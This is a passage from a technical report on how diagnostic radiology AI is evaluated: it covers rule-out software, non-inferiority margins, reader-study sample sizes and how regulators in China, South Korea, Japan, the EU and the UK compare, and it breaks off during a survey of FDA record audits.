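Sensitivity = Se(AI) × Se(radiologist) + C(diseased)

False-positive rate = F(AI) × F(radiologist) + C(healthy)

F is the share of healthy patients called positive, and each C is the covariance between the two decisions, which is zero if they are independent and positive if they tend to agree. Suppose the software flags 95 of 100 cancers and 300 of 1,000 healthy women. A radiologist reading every exam would catch 85 of the cancers and recall 100 of the healthy women.

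| Overlap between software and radiologist | Cancers found | Healthy women recalled |
|---|---|---|
| As large as possible | 85 | 100 |
| What chance would produce | 81 | 30 |
| As small as possible | 80 | 0 |

It helps if the software and the radiologist agree on the cancers, because the software then discards only cancers that the radiologist would have missed anyway. Agreement on the healthy women is harmful, because the software then passes on the scans that the radiologist will mistake for cancer. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves the equivalent result for ROC curves under several statistical models of how the software's and radiologist's scores are related. With the software's threshold fixed, the area under the combined curve rises with the correlation between their scores for diseased cases and falls with the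 correlation for healthy ones. The paper's projections from three sets of mammography data were consistent with the theory.

A standalone test is therefore not enough to evaluate rule-out software, because two products with the same sensitivity and specificity can lead to different results with the same radiologists. The maker needs both the software's scores and radiologists' readings for the same cases. Even then, some uncertainty remains, because radiologists may behave differently when they see only the scans the software has not ruled out. If 50 in 10,000 women have cancer, the software in the example would raise the share of cancer cases among the scans radiologists read from 0.5% to about 1.6%, and radiologists might become more likely to recall women.

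Here, the combined sensitivity of software and radiologist can never exceed the software's own, so a product that only just met an 80% goal could leave one in five diseased patients with scans unread by any radiologist. The goal is defensible for triage only because a radiologist still reads every scan.

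## Non-inferiority margins and claims of equal accuracy, 2005 to 2026

A study needs a non-inferiority margin to show that software is as good as a radiologist or as its predicate. Meeting an 80% goal cannot show this. The FDA's CADe guidance does not specify a margin, and the most detailed official advice on choosing one concerns drug trials.

### How drug regulators set a margin

When an effective treatment for a serious disease already exists, it is usually unethical to give patients a placebo. A company then compares its new drug with the existing one and has to show that the new drug is not too much less effective. FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) describes two steps for setting the margin. The company first estimates from past trials how much better than placebo the existing drug is, and usually takes the lower end of the 95% confidence interval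 as a cautious figure, called M1. If the new drug is less effective than the existing one by less than M1, it still has some effect. The company then uses clinical judgement to choose a smaller margin, M2, the largest loss of effect that would be acceptable.

The FDA's example is reteplase, a drug that dissolves clots after a heart attack. In past trials, an older drug, streptokinase, had reduced mortality by 2.6 percentage points, with a lower bound of 2.1. The FDA wanted any new drug to keep at least half of that 2.1-point benefit, so the reteplase trial had to rule out mortality 1.05 points higher than with streptokinase. It did, and the FDA approved reteplase.

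This reasoning assumes that the older drug works as well in the new trial as it did in the past, which the FDA calls the constancy assumption. If streptokinase had had no effect on the patients in the new trial, a new drug with no effect would have matched it.

European regulators put more weight on the clinical step. In its *Guideline on the Choice of the Non-Inferiority Margin* (2005), the European Medicines Agency rejects margins defined as a share of the existing drug's benefit, because a large loss of benefit can matter even when the existing drug works very well. The agency asks for evidence of how large a difference would be unimportant in the disease concerned, and suggests that a company could survey practitioners. It also says that a small study does not justify a wider margin.

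A draft replacement, EMA's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), was open for comment until 31 May 2026. Under the draft, a company that only wants to show its drug works at all can choose a margin that preserves a share of the existing drug's benefit. If the interval for that benefit is 10 to 16, a margin of 4 preserves at least 60% of the lower figure. But a company that wants to show its drug is nearly as good as the existing one needs a clinical reason for the margin.

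The FDA and the 2005 guideline both allow a wider margin for a product with an important advantage of another kind, such as better safety. The draft is stricter on this point, which matters for software sold as a way to save radiologists' time. Under the draft, a company planning a trial could not use an assumed advantage to justify a wider margin. It would have to demonstrate the advantage, and regulators would then weigh it against any loss of efficacy.

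### Why this is hard to apply to diagnostic accuracy

Image reading has no obvious placebo. If the equivalent is guessing, which gives an AUC of 0.5, a radiologist with an AUC of 0.86 provides a benefit of 0.36. Software that kept half of that benefit would have an AUC of 0.68, which is too low to be called nearly as good as the radiologist's.

For a new product that competes with a predicate, unaided reading is a better baseline, and the predicate's benefit is the improvement it gives readers. OsteoDetect, the wrist-fracture software, raised readers' AUC by 0.049, with a lower bound of 0.019, so preserving half of that lower bound would give a margin of about 0.01. For QuantX, with a lower bound of 0.002, the margin would be 0.001, and no affordable reader study could rule out such a small loss. A margin of 0.05 would be as large as the whole measured gain from either product, so a successor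 could meet it without helping readers at all.

The constancy assumption is also doubtful, because measured accuracy changes with the cases and the readers. Suppose radiologists catch 80% of subtle tumours and the software catches 70%, while both catch every obvious one. On a test set with only subtle tumours, the software is 10 percentage points worse. If four-fifths of the tumours are obvious, it is only 2 points worse and could easily pass with a five-point margin. Because an easy test set makes success more likely in a non-inferiority study but less likely in a superiority study, a maker has less reason to avoid an easy test set when testing for non-inferiority.

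Finally, accuracy is not a health outcome. Among 100,000 women with a cancer prevalence of 0.5%, a loss of five percentage points in sensitivity means 25 more missed cancers. How much harm that causes depends on how fast the cancers grow and when the next chance to find them comes. A loss in AUC can't even be converted into missed cancers without further assumptions.

### Margins that imaging studies have used

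Published margins for AUC include values from about 0.04 to 0.10. *Task-based assessment of neck CT protocols using patient-mimicking phantoms* set the margin at 5% of the reference protocol's AUC, or 0.042. *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening* used 0.05 in a study of software that removes probably normal mammograms before radiologists read them. *AI-powered prostate cancer detection* used 0.10 to compare MRI software with radiologists.

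These AUC margins can allow large losses in sensitivity. In the simplest ROC model, where scores for patients with and without the disease follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.90 corresponds to 70% sensitivity at 90% specificity. At the same specificity, sensitivity falls to 57% with an AUC of 0.85 and to 46% with an AUC of 0.80. A 0.05 margin may therefore be too wide where a ten-point loss in sensitivity would be unacceptable.

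Margins for sensitivity and specificity are often 5 or 10 percentage points. *Evaluation of single-view contrast-enhanced mammography as novel reading strategy* allowed a 10-point loss in sensitivity because the researchers considered anything larger unacceptable. That reason restates the margin without justifying it. Drug and other clinical trials also often leave their margins unjustified. *Non-inferiority trials*, a review of 168 articles in major medical journals, found a stated margin in 98% but a justification in only 45%.

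A single margin can be reasonable for one measure and far too wide for another. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) allowed a margin of five percentage points for both sensitivity and specificity. They took past mammograms from 45,602 women in England, which two people had originally read, and replaced the second reader with Google's software. In a reader study, 22 readers working in pairs then made the final decision on cases that needed arbitration.

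Two human readers gave false alarms for 3.5% of women without cancer, so a five-point loss in specificity would have more than doubled the false alarms. The result was much better than the margin required. With the software, specificity was 0.3 points higher (interval 0.0 to 0.6) and sensitivity was 1.2 points higher (−0.7 to 3.2). These intervals are strong evidence that accuracy was maintained in this study, whether or not the margin was reasonable.

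### Non-inferiority in MRMC studies

Chen, Petrick and Sahiner (2012), in *Hypothesis testing in noninferiority and equivalence MRMC ROC studies*, adapted the Obuchowski-Rockette and Dorfman-Berbaum-Metz methods to non-inferiority. They changed the hypothesis, the test and the sample-size calculation. The test statistic is:

t = (A(new) − A(comparator) + δ) / standard error

A is the mean AUC across readers and δ is the margin. The standard error is the same as in a superiority test, and the only change is the added δ. Showing non-inferiority is therefore mathematically the same as showing superiority to a comparator whose AUC is lower by δ.

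Equivalence is a stricter claim than non-inferiority because the difference must be smaller than δ in both directions. Chen and colleagues show that testing for equivalence amounts to two non-inferiority tests, one in each direction. If the difference is 0.03 with an interval from 0.00 to 0.06, the new method is non-inferior with a margin of 0.05, but the study has not shown equivalence. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting the interval for the difference alongside the test.

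Chen and colleagues illustrate the sample-size calculation with the aorta data that Hillis and Schartz also used. They calculate how many cases would give 80% power when the test-by-reader variance is 0.0001.

| Readers | Cases for a margin of 0.01 | Cases for a margin of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,898 | 710 |
| 5 | 330 | 213 |
| 10 | 174 | 118 |
| 15 | 142 | 97 |

These numbers are small for such tight margins because the calculation assumes that the new method's true AUC is 0.04 higher than the comparator's. With a margin of 0.01, the assumed difference is 0.05 above the non-inferiority limit. If the two methods were equally good, the difference would be only 0.01 above it. A study with ten readers would then have about a 50% chance of success even with an unlimited number of cases, because variation in how readers respond to the new method would create too much uncertainty. A designer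 who uses the table for software that is only as good as its comparator will run a study that is much too small.

### How many cancers a margin requires

The arithmetic is easier to follow for sensitivity in a trial with two separate groups of patients. Suppose the true sensitivity is 90% in both arms, the designers want 80% power, and they use a one-sided 2.5% test, which matches a two-sided 95% interval. The number of diseased cases needed in each arm is:

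n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / δ²

| Margin | Diseased cases per arm | People screened per arm at a prevalence of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 141 | 28,000 |
| 5 points | 565 | 113,000 |
| 3 points | 1,570 | 314,000 |
| 2 points | 3,530 | 706,000 |

Halving the non-inferiority margin quadruples the required sample size. Researchers are therefore strongly tempted to choose a margin to fit the number of patients available, a practice the EMA warned against in 2005.

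The required sample size also depends on the assumption that the two arms have equal sensitivity. If the new method's true sensitivity is 88%, two points below the comparator's, a five-point margin requires about 1,700 cancers per arm, because the true difference is only three points from the margin.

A less strict significance test requires fewer cancers. The contrast mammography study used a one-sided 5% test, so it planned for 112 cancers with a ten-point margin, compared with 141 in the table. The EMA draft calls for the stricter 2.5% level.

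Using both methods on the same patients can reduce the required sample much further. If the two methods disagree on 10% of cancers, about 314 cancers are enough for a five-point margin, compared with 565 in each of two separate groups. An enriched reader study also avoids the need to screen large numbers of people to find those cancers.

None of these figures includes variation among readers. Suppose each arm has ten different radiologists, whose true sensitivities vary with a standard deviation of five points. Chance differences between the two groups of radiologists would alone create more uncertainty than a five-point margin allows, however many cancers the study included. The trial would need at least 16 radiologists per arm, and in practice more. This problem mostly disappears if the same radiologists work under both conditions.

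### "No significant difference" is not equality

Suppose radiologists catch 45 of 50 cancers and software catches 40 of another 50. The difference in sensitivity is −10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −24 to +4. This difference is not statistically significant, but that does not show the two are equally accurate, because the software could be missing about a quarter of the cancers that radiologists would find.

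May, Guillerman and colleagues (2018), in *Unfounded conclusions of equivalence in diagnostic accuracy studies*, called this mistake pervasive in paediatric radiology abstracts. It also appears in AI research. In *TriALS* (2026), a benchmark for outlining liver tumours on CT, the best algorithm had a Dice coefficient of 0.791. Two radiologists compared with each other on 16 cases averaged 0.742, with an interval from 0.540 to 0.934. *TriALS* calls the algorithm "consistent with human-level performance" because its score falls inside that interval, but a score of 0.55 would also have fallen inside it.

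*Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Biparametric MRI for Detecting Prostate Cancer* planned a secondary analysis to test non-inferiority of AUC in a study with 3 readers and 98 cases, a size chosen to detect a difference of 0.20. A study just large enough to detect that difference has a confidence interval of roughly ±0.14. Even if the two methods were equally accurate, it would probably fail to rule out a loss of 0.10, let alone 0.05.

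### Margins chosen after the results

Suppose a company runs a study to show that its software improves sensitivity, and finds a difference of −1 point with an interval from −6 to +4. The study has failed to show an improvement, but the company could then set a margin of seven points and declare the software non-inferior. If the interval had reached −9, it could have set a margin of ten. Because a company can always find a passing margin after seeing the result, meeting a margin chosen that way is not evidence of non-inferiority.

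The FDA says that such an unplanned finding is not enough to show non-inferiority, and the EMA draft strongly discourages setting or changing a margin afterwards. The company can still publish the interval and let others judge whether a possible six-point loss matters to them.

Switching from testing for non-inferiority to testing for superiority is much safer than the reverse, because the threshold for superiority is always zero. The FDA generally accepts this switch without a statistical penalty if the study has one main endpoint and one dose of the drug, though under the EMA draft the company should plan it in advance.

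### Drift through successive predicates

If each product in a chain of 510(k)s only has to be non-inferior to its predicate, accuracy can decline step by step. Drug researchers call this "biocreep", and the protocol for *Ultra-low dose of rituximab in rheumatoid arthritis* cites it as a reason to keep margins small.

A product that is truly five points worse than its predicate has only a 2.5% chance of passing a test with a five-point margin, so the worst case, a loss of five points per generation, is unlikely. A product with a smaller loss is much more likely to pass. In a study with 565 cancers per arm, one that is two points worse passes about 36% of the time. If five successive products each lose two points and still pass, sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%.

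The effect could be more serious for software that benefits readers only slightly. If a first product raises readers' AUC by 0.05 and each successor loses 0.01 of that gain, the fifth successor provides no benefit. For CADe, the requirement to improve reader performance should prevent this if each company measures the improvement against unaided reading. It offers less protection if the company infers the improvement from a standalone comparison with the predicate.

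None of this shows that drift has happened. Newer software may well be more accurate than its predicate. According to slides from the statisticians' federation EFSPI, the standard remedy for drift is always to use the best comparator or the same one. An early product may no longer be on sale, but studies can keep using unaided reading as the comparator for as long as radiologists still work without software.

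### Comparing an algorithm with a group of readers

A claim that software "matches radiologists" usually compares the algorithm's accuracy with the average accuracy of several readers on the same cases. The variance of that difference is:

Variance = V_AI + [V_R + V_e + (J − 1) × Cov2] / J − 2 × Cov_AI

V_AI is the chance variation in the algorithm's accuracy due to the selection of cases. V_R is the variance of the readers' true accuracies, and Cov_AI is the covariance between the algorithm's error and a reader's error. J, V_e and Cov2 mean the same as before.

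V_R is the important term. Each reader's general skill cancels out in a comparison of aided and unaided reading, but not in a comparison of readers with an algorithm. If readers' true AUCs have a standard deviation of 0.05, four readers give an interval of about ±0.08 even with unlimited cases. The study could then show non-inferiority with a margin of 0.05 only if the algorithm were clearly better than the readers. Treating the readers as fixed would avoid this problem but limit the claim to those four people.

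*A Versatile Foundation Model for AI-enabled Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) reports that its model "matches senior radiologists" in assigning mammograms to standard risk categories. The model scored 52.9% and the senior radiologists 51.1% on macro-F1, a measure that gives each category equal weight. But the study had six readers across three levels of experience, so at most four could have been senior, and their average is weak evidence about senior radiologists in general.

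Averaging sensitivity and specificity across readers can also make them look worse than they are. Suppose an algorithm and two radiologists all have the same ROC curve, with an AUC of 0.90. One radiologist recalls few patients, with 40% sensitivity and 98% specificity. The other recalls many, with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. Their average sensitivity is 65% and their average specificity is 84%. At 84% specificity, the algorithm has 79% sensitivity, so it seems to beat the radiologists by 14 points even though all three distinguish disease from health equally well. A fairer analysis compares AUCs, or compares the algorithm with each reader at that reader's own specificity.

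Whoever sets the reference standard can also influence the comparison. In *Artificial Intelligence to Assess Dental Findings from Panoramic Radiographs* (2025), software was 67.9 percentage points more sensitive than the average of four readers for dark areas around the roots of teeth, and its specificity was non-inferior with a five-point margin. Requiring both better sensitivity and non-inferior specificity is sensible, because software that flags everything would fail. But the result means the average reader caught less than a third of these findings, possibly because the readers and the people who set the reference standard had different ideas of what counts as a finding.

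Another approach needs no reference standard. *SIFTING* (2026), a study of software that extracts lung cancer stages from written reports, repeatedly replaced one randomly chosen expert with the software and checked whether agreement within the group fell by more than 0.5%. This tests whether the software is interchangeable with an expert, but it would not reveal an error that the software and the experts all share.

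### Why beating readers does not show that it helps them

An algorithm can be more accurate than the average reader and still do little for readers who use it, because they have to recognise when it is right. In *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026), clinicians diagnosed throat disease from voice recordings. The model was right 71.4% of the time and the clinicians 49.8%. After seeing a card with the model's output, the clinicians reached 56.8%, closing about a third of the gap. They corrected 99 wrong answers but also abandoned 43 right ones. Some of the improvement may have come from a second look at the case. Radiologists face a similar problem in deciding when to trust a model's output on images.

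Radiologists sometimes cannot see what the software has found. *A Deep Learning System for Rapid and Accurate Warning* (2024) describes a CT scan of a patient with a dangerous disorder of the aorta. The model gave a very high probability of disease and showed where the lesion was, but the radiologists rejected the diagnosis because the signs were almost invisible on that type of scan.

The breast-screening study gives the clearest measure of how much can be lost at arbitration, when people make the final decision. Warren and colleagues followed the women for 39 months, so they could check whether the software had flagged cancers that were diagnosed later. Among 136 cancers diagnosed between screening rounds, the software or the first reader had flagged 32.4%, compared with 15.4% for the two human readers. After arbitration the figures were 8.8% and 5.9%, so most of the software's apparent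 advantage had disappeared.

The arbitrators overruled 93 correct recalls by the software. The researchers knew where the cancer was in 84 of these cases, and in 36 of the 84 the software had marked the wrong place, which helps explain the arbitrators' decisions. A standalone test that ignores location would have counted those 36 recalls as correct.

Aided readers can also do better than the algorithm. In the mammography study with six readers, mid-level radiologists improved from 46.1% to 56.4% with the model's help, compared with 52.9% for the model alone. This is possible when the software and the reader make different mistakes and the reader can tell which is right. Mastrianni and colleagues modelled software that rules cases in or out, and found that combining it with radiologists could beat either alone when the two were closely matched. When the software was far more accurate, every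 combination they modelled on one mammography dataset beat the radiologists but fell short of the software alone. Radiologists using an algorithm may therefore score higher or lower than the algorithm does on its own.

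## What regulators outside the United States ask for, 2017 to 2026

China publishes detailed advice on reader studies, including a worked example of a sample size calculation with a non-inferiority margin. South Korea, the European Union and the United Kingdom let the company choose these numbers, and they differ on whether the company needs a reader study.

### China: better reading, with a worked example

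China's Center for Medical Device Evaluation reviews devices for the national regulator. Its 2019 review points for deep-learning software, *深度学习辅助决策医疗器械软件审评要点*, focused on data quality, performance on new data and the risks of clinical use. Its 2023 guideline, *人工智能辅助检测医疗器械（软件）临床评价注册审查指导原则*, covers the clinical evaluation of AI that helps doctors detect abnormalities. Like the FDA's guidance, the guideline is not binding, and a company may use another method if it can justify the choice.

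The guideline covers CADe but excludes CADx, triage and products that detect and classify several kinds of abnormality at once, although makers of the excluded products can follow the parts that apply. China puts CADe in class III, its highest-risk class, and the 2020 review points for pneumonia software, *肺炎CT影像辅助分诊与评估软件审评要点（试行）*, put triage there too. The United States puts both in class II.

A company normally has to run a controlled study that compares doctors using the software with doctors working alone. For software that analyses stored images, the guideline favours a multi-reader multi-case (MRMC) study with doctors of different seniority. Past images are acceptable if the hospital collected them consecutively and the company did not use them in development. The company must justify the number of readers and show overall superiority on either AUC or sensitivity. If it shows superiority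 on sensitivity, specificity must be non-inferior.

The reference standard can be a confirmed clinical diagnosis or the judgement of an expert panel whose members are not readers in the study. The guideline cites a typical washout of four to six weeks for crossover studies. It also recommends hiding details such as age and medical history from the readers. A radiologist in a clinic usually has that information, so unaided reading may be harder in the study than in practice.

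An appendix gives a worked example of a study of lung-nodule software, with 12 readers, 80% power and a one-sided test at the 2.5% significance level. The figures are illustrative, and companies can adjust them.

| Endpoint | Assumed effect of the software | What the study must show | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | +0.05 | A gain above zero | 87, half with nodules |
| Sensitivity, counted by nodule | +6.9 points | A gain above zero | 58 with nodules |
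| Specificity, counted by patient | −5.5 points | A loss smaller than 10 points | 157 without nodules |

The sensitivity and specificity requirements add up to 215 cases, which is also enough for the AUC. The appendix then assumes that 5% of cases will drop out and another 5% will be excluded, and gives a total of 228. That total covers only one of the two losses. Covering both would take about 240 cases.

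A study of this size also has less than the stated 80% chance of success, because it has to pass on both sensitivity and specificity. If the two results are independent, the probability of passing both is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. The count of 58 patients assumes that each patient has two nodules and that these are as informative as nodules in two different people. If a reader who misses one nodule in a patient tends to miss the other, the study needs more patients.

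The 10-point margin is the most questionable number. The appendix takes it from the lower limit of a confidence interval for the specificity of an existing product, Riverain's ClearRead CT. That limit depends partly on the size of the earlier study, so a smaller study could justify a wider margin. Setting the margin this way does not address whether 100 extra false alarms per 1,000 people without nodules would be acceptable. The guideline's main text has the same weakness, because it tells companies to base margins on trials of similar products or on authoritative literature, though it does require them to explain their choice.

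A separate guideline on lung-nodule CT software, *肺结节CT图像辅助检测软件注册审查指导原则* (2024), contains the centre's advice on testing the algorithm itself. A company must report confidence intervals for every measure, results by nodule size (for example 4–5, 5–8, 8–10 and 10–30 mm), and the formula and assumptions behind its sample size. It should also collect data from all the main regions of China and check whether performance varies with age, sex, scanner maker, radiation dose and slice thickness. If the software does worse in some group, the instructions for use must restrict its use.

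The guideline does not set a number of cases or a pass mark. For agreement on nodule type, it specifies a kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of at least "N%" and lets the company choose N.

It also asks companies to set thresholds for recall (sensitivity) and for precision, the share of the software's marks that are real nodules. Like positive predictive value, precision rises with the amount of disease in the test set, so a company could meet the precision threshold by choosing patients with many nodules.

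### South Korea: accuracy against a confirmed diagnosis

South Korea's Ministry of Food and Drug Safety (MFDS) issued its first guideline on AI devices in November 2017. The third version, *인공지능 의료기기의 허가·심사 가이드라인(민원인 안내서)* (2022), is non-binding. Under it, a company can show clinical effectiveness with a prospective study, a retrospective study or a combination of the two. A retrospective study can compare the software's output with the confirmed diagnoses in patients' medical records. MFDS doesn't ask for a reader study in the guideline or specify a number of cases or a margin. The sample application form has the entries "sensitivity: OO% or more" and "specificity: OO% or more", with the figures left blank.

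The test data must be independent of the training data, and should come from Korean patients unless the company can show that ethnic differences do not matter. In the guideline's example of a reference standard, software that looks for lung cancer on chest X-rays is tested on images from patients whose diagnosis was confirmed by CT or MRI. CT is a much better standard than a second opinion on the same X-ray, but doctors mostly order a CT when something already looks wrong. A test set restricted to patients with a CT is therefore open to verification bias, which would make the software's sensitivity look too high.

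MFDS can waive the clinical trial requirement if a new device has the same intended use and operating principle as an approved one. The comparison between the two devices covers the type of machine-learning model and the characteristics of the training data, such as patients' ages and the severity of their disease. For an equivalent product, MFDS requires only this comparison and no performance data. Similarity on these points is weak evidence of similar accuracy, since two networks of the same type can perform quite differently. Retraining that improves accuracy without a design change needs no new approval.

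MFDS revised the guideline on 7 May 2025. According to the law firm Shin & Kim's *식약처, 디지털의료기기 관련 가이드라인 6종 제개정* (2025), that round of revisions aimed to standardise applications, clarify which products count as digital medical devices and match the wording of a new law. None of these aims concerns study design. MFDS has separate guidance on trial design for companies that need a trial, and it has agreed principles with Singapore's regulator, HSA. HSA's *guiding principles for conducting clinical trial for machine learning enabled mds* call an adequate sample size crucial and link it to the disease, the endpoints and the statistical power.

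### Korea's guideline on generative AI

On 24 January 2025 MFDS published a guideline for medical devices that use generative AI, which Shin & Kim's *식약처, 세계 최초 생성형 인공지능 의료기기 허가·심사 가이드라인 발표* (2025) describes as the first in the world. It has separate criteria for products with and without a medical foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. MFDS (2025) says the guideline includes case studies and advice on drafting an application. *Regulatory Approaches to Cybersecurity Risk Management for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software* lists hazards from the guideline, including hallucination, inconsistent or irrelevant answers, and output with no indication of its uncertainty.

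These hazards are hard to express as sensitivity and specificity. A draft report can correctly record pneumonia but put it in the wrong lung, or include a tube the patient does not have.

In June 2026 MFDS approved M4CXR, Deepnoid's software for drafting chest X-ray reports, which covers 41 types of finding. In a retrospective trial at several hospitals, the company compared the rate of wrong diagnoses in M4CXR's drafts with the rate in radiologists' reports, and found the drafts non-inferior overall and in every hospital, age group and clinical setting (Kim, 2026, *DEEPNOID Inc. Receives Product Approval from the Ministry of Food and Drug*).

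Kim gives neither the margin nor the number of cases, so the result is hard to interpret. The margin is especially important for the subgroup results. If the software and the radiologists each independently made mistakes in 10% of reports, a subgroup of 200 cases would give a confidence interval of about ±6 percentage points for the difference in their error rates. Passing in every subgroup therefore requires large subgroups, a wide margin or software that makes clearly fewer mistakes than the radiologists.

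The trial, as Kim describes it, also did not test whether radiologists who edit the drafts catch the errors in them.

### Japan: review points and planned updates

Japan had official advice on reader studies before the current generation of software. *コンピュータ診断支援装置の性能評価 開発ガイドライン２０１５（手引き）* (2015), a development guide from the economy ministry (METI) and the national medical research agency (AMED), has appendices on reading experiments, gold standards, how many hospitals should supply data and how many cases to collect. In May 2019 the health ministry issued evaluation indices for AI that supports image diagnosis, which list points for companies and reviewers to consider and are not binding.

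The Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency (PMDA), which reviews applications, then published *Review Point for Computer-Aided Diagnosis Program to Support Interpretation of Medical Images* (2023), which sets out what its reviewers look at. Since September 2021 the ministry has also let companies test diagnostic devices on existing images without treating the test as a formal clinical trial, provided that patients undergo no extra procedures. This makes a retrospective reader study considerably easier to run.

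Japanese companies have lately been more concerned with what happens after approval. Under a scheme called IDATEN, a company can have planned improvements approved in advance, much as it can with a predetermined change control plan in the United States. *Final Study Report for Review of SaMD utilizing AI* (2026), from JFMDA, the federation of device-makers' associations, examines how to make better use of IDATEN and how far reviewers need the concept of "product identification" for software that keeps changing.

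### The European Union: the maker justifies the evidence

In the European Union, organisations called notified bodies assess most radiology AI under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017. Software whose output informs diagnosis is in class IIa or higher, depending on how much harm a wrong decision could cause. The regulation requires a clinical evaluation, but the maker specifies how much clinical evidence is enough and justifies that choice.

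MDCG 2020-1, guidance that the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group published in March 2020, divides the evidence for software into three parts. For software that marks lung nodules on chest X-rays, they would look roughly like this:

- Valid clinical association: nodules can be an early sign of lung cancer, which the maker can establish from the literature.
- Technical performance: the software reliably marks nodules in the images it receives.
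- Clinical performance: the marks are useful for the intended patients when the intended users have them.

A reader study is an obvious way to provide the last part, but the guidance does not require one. It also sets no number of readers or cases, no margin and no performance goal, so much depends on the notified body's judgment. The EU does not publish anything like the FDA's decision summaries for most of this software, so outsiders often cannot find out what evidence a product passed on.

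The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for makers of AI medical devices that a notified body has to assess, which it classes as high-risk. Makers must use suitably representative data, allow for human oversight, and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which they must declare in the instructions for use. The Act gives no figure for that level. As adopted, it would have applied these duties from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028 at the latest, and a month later it proposed changes that would leave more of the detail to medical device law.

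### The United Kingdom: approval for sale and approval for use

The UK separates permission to sell software from the decision to use it in the National Health Service (NHS). The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) oversees sales. It still applies regulations from 2002, which set no reader study size or accuracy goal, and it accepts devices with the EU's CE mark in Great Britain.

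The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the NHS on which technologies to use. It updated its evidence standards framework in August 2022 to cover AI. Meeting the framework is not a legal condition of sale. NICE asks for evidence that a product delivers the benefits its maker claims and that these benefits can be achieved in practice. It sets no margin and no number of readers or cases, but it considers effects on patients, staff and costs as well as accuracy.

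In September 2023, NICE assessed AI for chest X-rays of patients whose family doctors had referred them. It concluded that the software needed more research before routine NHS use, including on how a clinician with the software compares with a clinician alone, and how the software affects the number of CT scans and the time to diagnosis.

The use of AI in UK breast screening also depends on the UK National Screening Committee, which advises ministers. In a 2021 review for the committee, Karoline Freeman and colleagues found that 34 of 36 AI systems in three large retrospective studies were less accurate than a single radiologist, and all 36 were less accurate than two or more radiologists deciding together. They judged the evidence too weak to support using AI in the programme and called for prospective studies. They also wanted data on the types of cancer that AI finds, because detecting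 more slow-growing disease can lead to unnecessary treatment. Measuring sensitivity on an enriched test set would not provide that data. Warren and colleagues' later study of English mammograms, with 39 months of follow-up, comes closer, but it was also retrospective.

### The international principles and a comparison

Regulators from the United States, the EU, the UK, China, Japan, South Korea and several other countries coordinate through the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF). In January 2025 it published ten guiding principles for good machine learning practice, none of which sets a numerical requirement, such as a sample size or margin. Among other things, the principles call for test data independent of the training data, a reference standard fit for purpose, testing under clinically relevant conditions and attention to how people and the software perform together.

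The forum's work has influenced national rules. South Korea revised its guideline in 2022 to match an earlier IMDRF document on machine learning. Such principles can spread a common vocabulary and good habits, but a company can't plan a study from them.

| Document | Reader study | Readers and cases | Margin or goal | Reference standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, detection guideline (2023) | Normally, aided against unaided | No minimum; example has 12 readers and 228 cases | Superiority overall; example allows a 10-point loss of specificity | Confirmed diagnosis or independent panel |
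| China, lung-nodule guideline (2024) | Covers mainly the algorithm alone | No number; company must justify | Company sets thresholds | Company describes who labelled the images and how |
| South Korea, AI devices (2022 version) | Not requested | No number | Company states sensitivity and specificity | Confirmed diagnosis, such as CT for a chest X-ray |
| Japan, development guide (2015) | Appendix on reading experiments | Appendices on numbers of cases and hospitals | No separate appendix | Appendix on gold standards |
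| EU, MDCG 2020-1 (2020) | Possible, not required | No number | None | Left to the maker |
| UK, NICE framework (2022) | Possible, alongside evidence from practice | No number | None | None specified |
| IMDRF principles (2025) | Attention to people and software together | No number | None | Fit for purpose |

### One chest X-ray product in three places

Suppose a company has software that marks possible lung nodules on chest X-rays, and wants to sell it in China, South Korea and the UK.

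In China, the company would plan a reader study. It would need its own pilot data because the worked example concerns CT. A study of the same size would have 12 doctors each read 228 cases twice, or 5,472 readings. The doctors would have to find more nodules with the software than without it.

In South Korea the company could collect X-rays from patients with a confirmed diagnosis and test the software on them without readers. If it chose a sensitivity goal of 80% and the true sensitivity was 90%, 120 patients with nodules would give it about an 86% chance of success, as in the triage example. If MFDS had already approved an equivalent product, the company might not need a clinical trial.

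In the UK the company could sell the software with a CE mark, but widespread NHS use would depend on the answers to the questions NICE asked in 2023. Suppose the software has the effects assumed in the Chinese example, a gain of 6.9 percentage points in sensitivity and a loss of 5.5 percentage points in specificity. Among 10,000 patients, 100 of whom have cancer, doctors using it would find about 7 more cancers and raise about 545 more false alarms. The product could pass in China with these results, but an NHS hospital would want to know how many of the 545 patients would have a CT scan and whether those scans would delay other patients.

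A single crossed reader study could probably satisfy both Asian regulators if its CT-confirmed cases included Korean and Chinese patients and it reported the software's standalone results on the same images. It would not answer NICE's questions about CT scans and waiting times, which need data from hospitals using the software.

Regulators' demands would change again if the company added other findings, such as fluid around the lungs and rib fractures. The product would then fall outside the direct scope of China's detection guideline, and South Korea would require a review of clinical data for the new indications. If the product also drafted whole reports, Korea's generative AI guideline would apply. M4CXR's approval there, based on a comparison with radiologists' reports, provides a precedent.

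## Published evidence for cleared devices and the claims made from it, 2021 to 2026

A regulator sees a company's full results, but a hospital usually sees only what the company or the regulator publishes. For most American products, that is a 510(k) summary, a short document that the company writes and the FDA posts online. Several research teams have searched these records for evidence and found much of it missing. That does not prove the testing was poor, because a summary may describe the testing in two paragraphs whether the company studied the product carefully or hardly at all.

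### Audits of the public record

Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, reviewed the FDA's web pages for all 903 AI devices listed by the end of August 2024, about three-quarters of them in radiology. They found a clinical performance study for 505 devices (55.9%). For 218 (24.1%), the company stated that it had done none, and for the other 180 they could not tell whether there had been one. Details were sparse even for the devices with a study.

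| Published detail | Devices, out of the 505 with a study |
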